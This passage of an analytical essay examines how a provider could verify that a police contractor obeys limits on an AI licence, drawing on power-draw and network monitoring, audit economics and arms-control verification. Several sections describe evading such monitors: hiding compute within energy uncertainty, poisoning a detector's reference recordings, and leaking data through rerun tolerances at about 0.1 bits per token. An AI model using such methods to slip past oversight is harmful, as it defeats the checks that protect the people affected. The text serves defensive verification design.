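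Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much computing an operator could hide from a power meter. The energy needed for an operation varies with the chip's voltage, the numbers involved and the format in which the chip stores them, and the operator controls all three. The reviewer has to accept any total that honest work could have produced. The energy available therefore limits hidden operations to

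(*r*<sub>high</sub> − *r*<sub>low</sub>) × *D* / *r*<sub>hidden</sub> + *E* / *r*<sub>hidden</sub>

where *D* is the number of declared operations, *r*<sub>high</sub> and *r*<sub>low</sub> are the most and least energy that each might need, *r*<sub>hidden</sub> is the least energy that a hidden operation needs, and *E* is the uncertainty about the energy used for everything else. For example, suppose an operator declares 100 operations that could take between 1 and 1.5 joules each. It performs them for 100 joules, but the reviewer must accept a reading of 150. If *E* is zero and hidden operations take 1 joule each, the operator can hide 50 of them, provided the machine has time to run them.

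Using measurements from NVIDIA A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that the meter might not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a faster number format. They also demonstrated a schedule that hid work equal to at least 0.41 of capacity. Under the strictest extra conditions they considered, the limit on hidden work fell to 0.059 of capacity, which would still be about 127,000 requests a month on the contractor's ten chips. They also assumed that the meter is accurate and that the declared work really ran.

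### Recognising the kind of work

Other researchers have tried to identify what kind of work a chip is doing rather than how much. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that NVIDIA chips already produce, including temperature, memory use and power. The method needs no access to the operator's code, model or data, and adds no measurable load to the chip. But software under the operator's control reports the readings, so the operator could forge them or replay old ones.

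An external sensor avoids that weakness. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training a model, running a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise on a detector that had not seen it before. The detector caught at least 99 percent of cases for three of the disguises. The fourth mixed small training updates with ordinary use, and the detector caught only 48 to 88 percent of those cases, depending on the model. Adding a rule designed for that disguise raised detection to at least 98 percent.

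Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the declared work first and then flagged anything that looked different from it. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used one chip and one small model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) extended the search for hidden training to a whole data centre, using simulated power data.

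Kimpson also showed how an operator could disable the monitor. The alarm threshold was set from 340 five-second recordings of declared work. Adding 18 recordings of training raised the threshold enough to hide one form of disguised training completely, without causing any alarms on declared work that would have revealed the problem. The reviewer therefore has to watch the reference recordings being made, then test the monitor with hidden work that closely resembles the declared work.

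Even a perfect version of these detectors would do little to help verify the police licence, because they distinguish training from other work. A search about a suspect and a search about a neighbour run the same model in the same way, and probably draw nearly the same current.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

A network record is closer to what the police reviewer needs, because it contains the requests themselves. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the reviewer, while the operator kept the original data. The reviewer could later pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there would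 rerun the requests and compare the results with the recorded answers, without showing the reviewer the text.

If an operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The challenges cover only traffic that passed through the device. The reviewer must still physically monitor the site to make sure that no other cable, radio or terminal connects the machines to the outside.

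The operator and the reviewer would not have to trust the same processor. Optical splitters would give the operator a copy of everything sent to the reviewer, so the operator could confirm that only hashes were leaving. The device would also remove places where an operator could hide messages, such as unused fields in data packets and the timing between packets. Some fields need random values, which both sides would help generate so that neither could choose them.

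An operator could still get some hidden messages through. Computers don't always produce exactly the same answer when they rerun a request, so the check has to allow small differences, which the operator could use as a code. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token, a token being a word or part of a word. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. If the police contractor's 2 million answers averaged 500 tokens each, it could leak about 12 megabytes a month, enough for thousands of short profiles. The contractor would need considerable skill to do this, and more exact reruns could remove most of the opportunity.

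Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the device in hardware. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Similar equipment already monitors traffic in finance and military networks, so the device may be easier to build than a tamper-proof AI chip. For a contractor with a few machines in one room, it also seems a more practical starting point than measuring power use.

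### What a receipt cannot show about purpose

Even an unaltered record of every request, with proof of which model and safeguards handled it, would not show the reviewer how an officer used the answer. Suppose an officer gives the correct case number and asks where a suspect spends weekends. The model answers that the suspect stays with a sister, and the officer uses the address to watch the sister, who is not named in any case file. Term 1 of the redrafted clause permits the request, and the receipt would be the same if the officer had used the answer to arrest the suspect.

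Petrie and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their proposal. When someone uses a device to find weaknesses in a computer system, the device cannot detect whether that person will repair or exploit them. It can distinguish permitted from forbidden uses only when the computations differ.

Recording more can help a little. The contractor could require officers to state a reason for each request, and the reviewer could compare it with the case file and later requests. If an officer's next ten searches concern the sister's street, the stated reason becomes harder to believe. But the officer writes the reason, and attestation shows only that nobody changed it afterwards. To learn what happened to the address, the reviewer would need evidence from outside the computer system, such as surveillance orders, court filings or the account of a colleague who knew why the officer wanted it.

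## Choose a reviewer who has reason to report the truth

A reviewer with complete and unaltered records can still misreport what they contain, or never open them.

### When the restricted party hires its own reviewer

Suppose the police contractor picks its own reviewer and pays it $500,000 a year. A reviewer that reports a breach will probably lose the work, and one known for leniency will attract other contractors. This can happen without a bribe. The contractor knows immediately whether a report is favourable, but the provider may never learn whether it is true.

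The Indian state of Gujarat has used such a system since 1996 to check pollution from factories. Each plant with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

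In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

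### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 of the plants at random for the new system, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per plant. This covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
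- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places for a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the rate but not which readings the colleges would check.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

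Late in the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at plants in the old system, without warning the auditors there. For airborne particles such as soot, auditors in the old system reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. The auditors reported that 73 percent of plants were at 75 to 100 percent of the limit, but the colleges found only 19 percent in that range.

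The table combines all the pollutants. Its third row follows from the other two, assuming auditors almost never reported a violation that the back-check did not find.

| | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Share of violations that received a false clearance | about 65% | about 14% |

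The new system therefore cut false clearances by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm's reports under the two systems. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant in the new system than at one in the old, a difference that better firms joining the new system cannot explain.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few very dirty plants in the old system increased the estimated difference, and capping the highest 1 percent of readings reduced it to 0.11.

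The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed what plants did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

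Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they describe these figures as far from definitive. In January 2015 the regulator changed its rules to require random assignment and accuracy checks, according to 3ie, which supported the study.

### What the design cannot separate

Every plant in the new system had random assignment, the fixed fee from a central pool, the back-checks and the accuracy bonus, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part alone.

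The evidence on the bonus is weaker. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system when the bonus began. This suggests that auditors became more truthful, but everyone in the new system became eligible at the same time, so another change at the start of that year could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that the back-checks had their own effect, because auditors in the old system reported more accurately after a college had recently checked one of their plants.

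Duflo and colleagues argue that each part would do little without the others. If nobody checks the work, auditors can pocket a higher fee or hand part of it back to the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with some back-checks. Random assignment also fails if the fee does not cover the cost of the samples. The experiment did not test these arguments, but they suggest that copying only the cheapest part would be risky.

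### Why reviewers and the reviewed collude

Economic theory gives similar reasons for combining these measures. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, modelled a principal who hires a supervisor to watch an agent. In the police case, the provider is the principal, the reviewer is the supervisor and the contractor is the agent. If the principal can see every payment between the other two, it can pay the supervisor a fixed amount, and the supervisor then gains nothing by lying.

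Hidden payments undo this solution. Tirole's example is an engineer who inspects a sample of a worker's output for faults. If the firm penalises the worker for faults, the engineer and the worker can both gain when the engineer reports too few and the worker shares the savings. In the extreme case, the firm never finds out the true quality, learns nothing from the engineer's reports, and would do better not to hire an engineer. But if the firm can observe something else related to the true quality, it can make the engineer's pay depend on that. The Gujarat back-checks served this purpose.

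Hidden payments are often favours instead of cash. Tirole notes that defence contractors give jobs to officials they have dealt with, and can always claim they hired the official for talent. A long relationship makes such favours easier to arrange, because either side can stop if the other fails to return them. Tirole saw this as a reason for organisations to keep these relationships short and to use outside auditors, consultants and officials who move between posts, although these people also need supervision.

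A supervisor can also accept money to stop looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model. A reviewer that never opens the police records could truthfully say it found no breach. The assurance report should therefore list the entries the reviewer read, so that a back-checker can read some of them too.

In *Contracting with Third Parties* (2009), Baliga and Sjöström are more optimistic about outsiders who might be corrupt. They describe an architect and a builder who agree to pay fines to a third party if their accounts of a project conflict. The builder and the third party could conspire to make the architect pay a fine, then share it. But if the architect pays in private, the third party can keep all the money and deny having received it, and the builder cannot prove otherwise to whoever enforces their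 secret deal. The main contract can therefore still work, provided that secret deals are no easier to enforce than the main contract.

In a second model, Baliga and Sjöström add a clause that lets the third party secretly report an attempt to collude. The other conspirator is then punished, which discourages anyone from making the offer. The police licence could use this idea by paying the reviewer for proof of a bribe offer and concealing the source of the report, so that the contractor would worry that any reviewer it approached might report it. The protection is weaker if the contractor and reviewer expect to work together for ten years, because the prospect of future business can enforce a secret deal without a judge.

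### How much the reviewer must stand to lose

The police contractor would gain $1 million from an undetected breach and lose $4 million from a detected one. It would therefore pay up to $5 million for a false clearance, assuming that an honest report would certainly expose it. A reviewer that cares only about money will refuse a bribe if

*q* × *L* > *B*

where *B* is the bribe, *q* is the probability that a back-check exposes the false clearance, and *L* is what the reviewer then loses. With a 10 percent back-check rate and a bribe of $5 million, the reviewer must stand to lose more than $50 million. At the 20 percent rate used in Gujarat, the figure is $25 million.

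These figures assume that a back-check always finds the truth. If it misses one false clearance in five, the required loss rises from $50 million to $62.5 million. But the contractor might offer only $4.5 million for a clearance with a 10 percent chance of being overturned, which would lower the required loss to $45 million. Repeated reports make a bigger difference. If the contractor needed a false clearance every month for a year, and each month carried a separate 10 percent chance of a back-check, the chance of at least one back-check would be 72 percent. The loss needed to deter a reviewer from taking $5 million for the whole year would then be only about $7 million.

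Even $7 million is far more than the reviewer would lose if the contractor stopped hiring it. At $500,000 a year, ten years of lost fees would come to $5 million, most of which would have gone to salaries and other costs. The rest of the loss has to come from other sanctions, such as a ban from all similar work, a forfeited bond, or personal penalties for the people who sign the report.

The size of the reviewer also matters. A specialist firm worth $3 million would go bankrupt before it lost $50 million. Without personal penalties or outside insurance, the threat of losing the firm would not outweigh a $5 million bribe, even if someone back-checked every report. A large firm has more to lose, but it may also hope to sell the contractor other services.

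The Gujarat auditors faced much smaller temptations. The accuracy bonus changed their pay by at most 17,500 rupees (about $350) per audit, though they may also have feared losing their certification. That was enough in a market where a false report might cost a few hundred dollars, but it would probably not sway a reviewer who has been offered millions.

### Fees, random assignment and rotation

The contractor can still pay for the review without controlling the payment. It could pay into a fund run by a body independent of both the contractor and the provider, and that body would pay the reviewer a fixed fee regardless of the findings. The fee has to cover the cost of reading the records. Any bonus should depend on whether the reviewer's findings agree with the back-checks, since a bonus for each breach found would encourage the reviewer to invent breaches.

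The same body could draw the reviewer at random from an approved list. Letting the provider choose would remove the contractor's influence but create another conflict, because the provider may want an excuse to suspend the service. Random assignment needs a reasonably long list. If only three firms can understand the records and are allowed to see police files, the contractor can do favours for all three. The shortage of assessors in the US defence programme suggests that finding enough qualified reviewers could be a serious obstacle.

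Rotation has a similar weakness if the restricted party picks the replacement. Gujarat already limited each audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant, but false reports were still common. A plant could replace one lenient firm with another. Rotation is much more useful if an independent body chooses the replacement, because the new reviewer can re-examine some of the old reviewer's findings. A tamper-evident log helps by preserving the evidence that both reviewers used.

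Frequent rotation also has a drawback, since each new reviewer must learn how the contractor's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better in complex fields such as financial auditing. The United States considered compulsory rotation for the auditors of public companies before it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Three former heads of the securities regulator testified in favour, but the proposal failed. The Act did restrict which other services auditors could sell to the companies they audited.

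For the police licence, a two-year term might be a sensible compromise. The contract could also bar the contractor from hiring the reviewer's staff or buying other services from the reviewer for several years afterwards. This would block the kind of job offer Tirole described. The back-checker needs similar limits. Duflo and colleagues used colleges as back-checkers that did not audit the plants in the study, but warned that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period. The same questions about appointment and pay apply to a review board that an AI company sets up for its own contracts.

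### Facebook's privacy assessments

The company under review ordinarily hires the reviewer, as Facebook did after its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The settlement took effect in 2012 and required Facebook to maintain a privacy programme and have it independently assessed within 180 days, then every two years for 20 years, according to EPIC (2018), a privacy group. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC. The FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process, but the Daily Herald reported that the agency's leaders recognised the potential for conflicts of interest. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the paper that the country had been trying to do the job "on the cheap".

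PwC tested a programme that Facebook had defined. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) described nine assertions about privacy, supported by 61 controls, or internal procedures. For its *Report of Independent Accountants* (2015), which covered the two years to February 2015, PwC asked questions, observed procedures and inspected evidence to judge whether the controls were effective. For its *Report of Independent Accountants* (2017), which covered the next two years, PwC again examined what it called "Management's Assertion". PwC concluded that the controls provided reasonable assurance of privacy, "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion" (quoted in MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*).

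The transfers in that headline took place during both periods. According to a complaint by the US securities regulator, SEC (2019), about 270,000 Facebook users were paid to take a researcher's personality survey in 2014. The survey app also collected data about their friends, which Facebook allowed at the time. Between the summer of 2014 and the spring of 2015, the researcher passed data on about 30 million US users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. This broke Facebook's rule against selling or transferring user data, a restriction on conduct that Facebook could not easily see.

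Facebook investigated in December 2015, after a newspaper contacted it about the story. The researcher and Cambridge Analytica admitted that he had given the company personality scores. Facebook told them to delete the data, and Cambridge Analytica later said it had done so. In June 2016 the researcher certified that he had deleted everything his app had collected. But he also disclosed that he had given Cambridge Analytica names, birthdays, locations and page likes, which contradicted what both had told Facebook six months earlier. Cambridge Analytica signed a similar certificate in April 2017. Both certificates came from the same people whose original account Facebook had learned was false.

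PwC dated its second report that month. According to the SEC, more than 30 Facebook employees learned of the improper transfer, including senior managers in the legal and privacy groups. It is unclear whether any of them told PwC. Facebook did not publicly acknowledge the violation until March 2018.

There were other warning signs inside the company. In a separate complaint, the Department of Justice (2019) alleged that Facebook let users restrict posts to their friends without making clear that developers of apps their friends used could also collect those posts. When Facebook audited a group of apps in September 2013, it found one that had made more than 450 million requests for data, about 33 for each monthly user. The complaint also alleged that Facebook considered how much developers spent on advertising when deciding whether to let them keep their access. A reviewer who examined the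 data requests would have been more likely to notice the problem than one who checked whether Facebook followed its procedures.

### The defence that the assessor met its scope

PwC can argue that it answered the question it was given. In June 2015 the FTC asked how far PwC's assessment covered companies that Facebook had bought. PwC replied that the order required a privacy programme for Facebook, so it had left out affiliates that operated independently, except where they used Facebook's controls. Facebook read the order the same way. A similar argument applies to Cambridge Analytica, because PwC had agreed to assess Facebook's controls, not to trace what every outside developer did with the data. PwC's assessment also gave "reasonable assurance", which does not mean that nothing went wrong.

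This is a fair defence against a charge of dishonesty. Shareholders alleged that PwC "improperly certified" the programme, in a complaint published by CPM Legal, but this is only an allegation. The defence is less reassuring for the users whose data was taken. As EPIC pointed out, the order prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting the steps it took to verify other companies' privacy protections. If Facebook's own description of its programme included only weak checks on developers, PwC could accurately report that they were working.

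PwC also addressed its 2015 answers to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded them to the FTC. PwC offered to speak to the agency's staff directly, but a protected party should be able to question the reviewer without the restricted party's help.

The Gujarat reforms would not have solved all of this, because back-checks can catch a reviewer's wrong answers but do not help if the restricted party has chosen too narrow a question. In Gujarat, auditors reported false readings, and a second measurement exposed them. Another accounting firm repeating PwC's tests of the same 61 controls might well have reached the same conclusion as PwC.

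PwC's next assessment did fault Facebook's protection of privacy, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. Facebook's controls, the scope of the assessment or PwC's willingness to criticise might have changed after the scandal. A new settlement gave the assessor and the FTC more tools to monitor the company, according to a statement by the FTC (2019). The settlement also required a committee of Facebook's board to meet the assessor without management present, and required Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to certify compliance every quarter, with civil and criminal penalties for false statements. A different firm, Protiviti, carried out a later assessment, and MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* described "gaps and weaknesses" in the company's response to the order.

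In the police case, the licence should set the reviewer's scope before the contractor has any breach to hide. It could require the reviewer to check the requests in the log and report whether any broke term 1. If the contractor wrote the scope, the reviewer might instead be asked whether the contractor had "appropriate controls to prevent unauthorised profiling". The reviewer could then confirm that every officer had attended a training course and had a working password, without ever looking at the search about the neighbour.

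## Let the reviewer see enough without spreading the secret

To check the police log, a reviewer has to read about suspects, witnesses and surveillance that the contractor may have no right to show anyone else. The provider needs to know much less, mainly whether anyone searched for a person outside the case files. Companies and courts already have ways to let an outsider examine a secret but share only a limited part of what they learn, such as a yes or no answer, a few printed pages or an edited summary.

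### An accountant who answers yes or no

A most-favoured-customer clause promises a buyer that no comparable customer pays less. If a supermarket buys coffee under such a clause, someone must read the seller's contracts with rival supermarkets to check that the seller is complying, but competition law may forbid the buyer to see those prices. *"Best prices" or "most favoured customer" clauses*, a guide by the law firm Travers Smith, recommends an audit by an independent third party who examines all the data but gives the buyer only aggregated conclusions.

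Royalty audits work in much the same way. In a contract from Law Insider's *Common use of Audit Rights Clause in Contracts*, the accountant owes a duty of confidentiality to Asthmatx, the company under audit. The accountant may tell Broncus, which receives the royalties, only whether Asthmatx reported its sales accurately and on what basis it paid. The party that wants the answer can also pay for the audit. Under an agreement published by CPUC, California's utilities regulator, one utility hires and pays an auditor to examine another utility's records, but must make sure the auditor does not give it customers' confidential information.

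The audited company could sue an accountant who broke this duty, but only if it found out. If the accountant tells the buyer a rival's price, nobody else may ever know. The reviewer's promise of secrecy is therefore another restriction that outsiders cannot observe.

Even an honest answer can reveal too much. If the accountant reports that the seller owes the supermarket a refund of $1 million, the supermarket can work out that a rival paid $9 a kilo. A plain "no" doesn't reveal the price, but the supermarket could find it by asking whether anyone paid less than $9.50, then less than $9, and so on. The contract should therefore specify the question and how often the supermarket may ask it.

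### Source code under a court's protective order

In a patent lawsuit over software, one company may need to study a competitor's source code, the human-readable text of a program. Judges allow this under a protective order, which limits who may see the code and what they may do with it. The *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information*, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, is a widely applicable template with optional terms for source code.

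Under those terms, a company's outside lawyers and approved experts can read the code, but its employees, including in-house lawyers, cannot. The experts must never have worked for either company or a competitor of either. Before showing an expert the code, the company must give the code's owner the names of everyone who has paid the expert over the past five years. The owner then has 14 days to object. If the two sides cannot agree, the judge decides, and the owner must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the need for the expert to see the code.

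The experts read the code in a locked room, on a computer with no connection to the internet or any other machine. The owner may watch them, but only to make sure they don't copy anything. They can ask for paper copies of limited portions they need for court documents. They must keep these copies locked up and record everyone who inspects the code.

Even with these protections, an expert will still remember the code afterwards, so the template includes an optional ban on certain later work. Anyone who has seen the code may not help write patents on the same subject until two years after the case ends. A police licence could similarly bar the reviewer's staff from working for private investigators or data brokers for a time.

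Each expert signs a promise to obey the order and accepts that breaking it may be punished as contempt of court. A judge can punish contempt directly, whereas an owner suing for breach of contract would usually have to prove what the leak cost. Breaking a private licence is not contempt unless a court adopts the licence's terms. The template also requires a side that discovers a leak to tell the owner immediately and try to retrieve the copies.

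Owners may be tempted to call everything secret. The template forbids indiscriminate secrecy labels, and the owner has to justify any label the other side challenges. The police contractor should also have to justify withholding a record.

In 2013 a court approved stricter terms for reviewing Apple's code, according to eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*. The plaintiff's reviewers had to give up their phones and use an encrypted computer supplied by Apple, even for their own notes. These terms protected the code, but the reviewers had to trust that their opponent's computer showed them the real code and did not record what they typed.

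### Clean teams in a merger

Two rivals planning to merge need to know a lot about each other's costs and customers. If the merger falls through, knowing each other's prices would weaken the competition between them. WilmerHale's *Pre-Merger Information Sharing* (2018) reports that the FTC, in guidance published that year, advised companies not to give detailed sensitive data to staff responsible for pricing, strategy or competitive planning. If companies must share such data, the FTC advised them to set up a clean team of people outside those roles.

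Outside lawyers vet the members of a clean team, which may also include consultants. The lawyers then review the team's reports and remove sensitive details before managers see them, according to Jones Day (2018). For example, the team might learn what a rival charges each of 300 customers and tell the board only that the merged company could save about 6 percent on deliveries. The board gets more than a yes or no, but it has to trust the team's calculation.

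The owner of source code has good reason to guard it, but merging companies may both want to share their prices because their customers would bear the cost. The companies' own confidentiality agreement therefore offers little protection, and the main sanction comes from the government. Donovan explains in *FTC Offers Advice on Avoiding Violations in Pre-Merger Negotiations and Due Diligence* that companies that exchange such data can violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain competition. JD Supra cites a 2013 case in which the FTC accused Bosley, a hair replacement company, of illegally exchanging such information. The residents in the police case are in a similar position to the customers, because if the provider and the contractor both preferred not to hear about a breach, neither would have much reason to insist on a proper report.

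### Managed access to a suspected weapons site

In arms control, an inspected state worries that inspectors will learn its military or commercial secrets, while other states worry that it will use secrecy as an excuse to hide a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with both worries through managed access, a negotiation over what inspectors may see.

*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the rules for challenge inspections, in which one member state requests an inspection of a site in another. No citizen of either state may join the inspection team. The inspected state must allow as much access as it can, but it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can clear papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical tests to showing whether banned chemicals or their traces are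 present. It can also limit the number of buildings that inspectors enter, as long as the inspectors choose which ones.

A state that covers something during an inspection must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not hiding a violation. It might lift part of the cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Similarly, if a judge had sealed a case file, the police contractor could show the reviewer the judge's order, the date and the case number while covering the rest.

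The inspected state can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. That is enough time to move a lot of equipment, so within 12 hours of their arrival the state must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, and the inspectors can later watch the exits themselves. In the police case, the tree heads that the contractor has already sent serve a similar purpose, because the contractor cannot remove a record undetected while it negotiates over access.

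Nobody knows how well these rules would work in a real dispute. More than twenty years after the treaty took effect, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) described such a request as unprecedented.

### Information barriers and the double problem

Nuclear warheads are harder to inspect than buildings, because measurements that show a warhead is real would also reveal its design. Past treaties avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers. A treaty that limited the warheads themselves would need a way to confirm that a sealed container held a warhead and not a dummy.

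One solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the secret measurements, analyses them internally and displays only the result. Britain and Norway built two prototypes from a joint design (Hoibraten, 2011). Each had a gamma-ray detector and a control unit that showed a green light if it found the right material and a red light if not. The team tested the idea with cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, to avoid handling weapons material, according to the UK government's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*.

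Each side has to trust the device for a different reason. The host, which owns the warhead, must be sure that the device does not leak the design, a check called certification. The inspector must be sure that the green light reflects a real measurement and that the host hasn't rigged it to come on for a box of scrap metal, a check called authentication. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, point out that a barrier which hides the secret well also hides the evidence the inspector would use to confirm the result. Each side also wants to be the last to examine the device in private, since whoever examines it last could tamper with it.

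MacArthur and colleagues propose that the two sides design the device together and build several copies. The host checks all of them. The inspector then picks one at random to use in the inspection and takes another home to dismantle. A host that had rigged only one copy could not know which one the inspector would dismantle, and if it rigged them all, the inspector would probably find out. The method relies on seals and guards to keep anyone from swapping the copies, and MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that the practical details are poorly understood.

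The same problem would arise if the reviewer used software on the contractor's computers to compare requests with case files. The contractor might fear that the software was copying the files, and the reviewer might fear that the contractor had altered it to always report compliance. Hardware attestation could help by letting both confirm which software was running.

A yes-or-no device also needs a rule for passing a warhead, which might be that it contains more than a certain amount of plutonium. Glaser, Barak and Goldston object in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that a host that knows the threshold also knows how much it can remove without being caught. If the threshold were two kilograms and the warhead held three, the host could remove almost a kilogram and still pass. Comparing each warhead with one known to be genuine would detect the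 removal, but requires a measurement that reveals far more.

### A proof that reveals nothing else

Glaser and colleagues looked for a way to make that comparison without recording the secret. They presented the idea at a conference in 2012 and then in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof, a technique from cryptography, convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

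Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the method with a game. Alice has two cups and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. Suppose each holds 30. Alice privately puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets and tells Bob to expect 100 in each after the cups are emptied into them. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each bucket, as Alice said he would. He learns that the cups match but not that they held 30.

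If the cups hold 30 and 40 marbles, Alice can cheat by putting 70 marbles in one bucket and 60 in the other. But Bob chooses which cup goes with which bucket, and half the time the totals will be 90 and 110. If they play five times with fresh buckets, Alice has only a 1 in 32 chance of going undetected.

With warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. The detectors are glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, and neutrons turn some of the droplets they hit into visible bubbles. The bubbles stay in the gel, so the tubes keep a count without electronics. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes an inspection that would go roughly as follows.

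1. The two sides agree on a total number of bubbles, such as 1,200, that each detector should show at the end. This is the number the beam would produce with nothing in its way.
2. The host privately preloads sets of detectors with the negative of a genuine warhead's image. If 400 bubbles' worth of neutrons would get through the warhead to a particular detector, the host gives that detector 800 bubbles in advance.
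3. The inspector decides at random which set of detectors to place behind the reference warhead, which both sides accept as genuine, and which to place behind each object under inspection.
4. The neutron beam passes through each object, and both sides measure the beam to make sure that it delivers the agreed dose.
5. Both sides count the bubbles. If an object matches the reference warhead, every detector shows about 1,200, and the image is blank.

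The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything either. A count of neutrons typically varies by about the square root of its average. If the host could place exactly 800 bubbles in a detector, only the other 400 would vary, by about 20. An inspector who saw many results could work out the secret 400 from that spread. The host therefore makes the preload with neutrons too, so that the total varies by about 35, as it would if nothing had been in the way.

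A host with fake warheads could prepare detectors to match the fakes. Suppose it presents the reference warhead and nine identical fakes, with nine sets of detectors made for the fakes and one for the real warhead. The inspector has a 1 in 10 chance of happening to give the real warhead the right set, in which case everything passes. Otherwise at least one object gets the wrong set, and if the test misses such a mismatch 10 percent of the time, the host's total chance of escaping is

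0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

Repeating the whole test independently would reduce this to under 4 percent.

### What the experiment showed, and what can go wrong

Philippe and colleagues tested the method with blocks of aluminium and steel instead of warheads. They hid the blocks under a box, placed seven detectors behind it, and compared one matching arrangement and four fakes with a reference. The matching arrangement produced only random variation. The test clearly revealed three fakes, which had the blocks swapped from left to right, a steel block added, or one removed. The result was less clear for the fourth, which had an aluminium block in place of a steel one. A matching object would produce a result that unusual about 1.3 percent of the time, so an inspector would probably want to repeat the test. The experiment used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

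The host's secret is safe only if everything goes as planned. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at the US weapons laboratory Sandia, critiques the 2014 proposal and points out that a failed test reveals part of the preload. If the beam never came on, the inspector would see all of it. A slightly misplaced object would leave faint edges in the image, and these could add up over many tests. The risk of exposure may discourage hosts from cheating, but it also penalizes honest mistakes. Showing the inspector that the equipment rejects fakes is hard too, since each rejection would reveal something.

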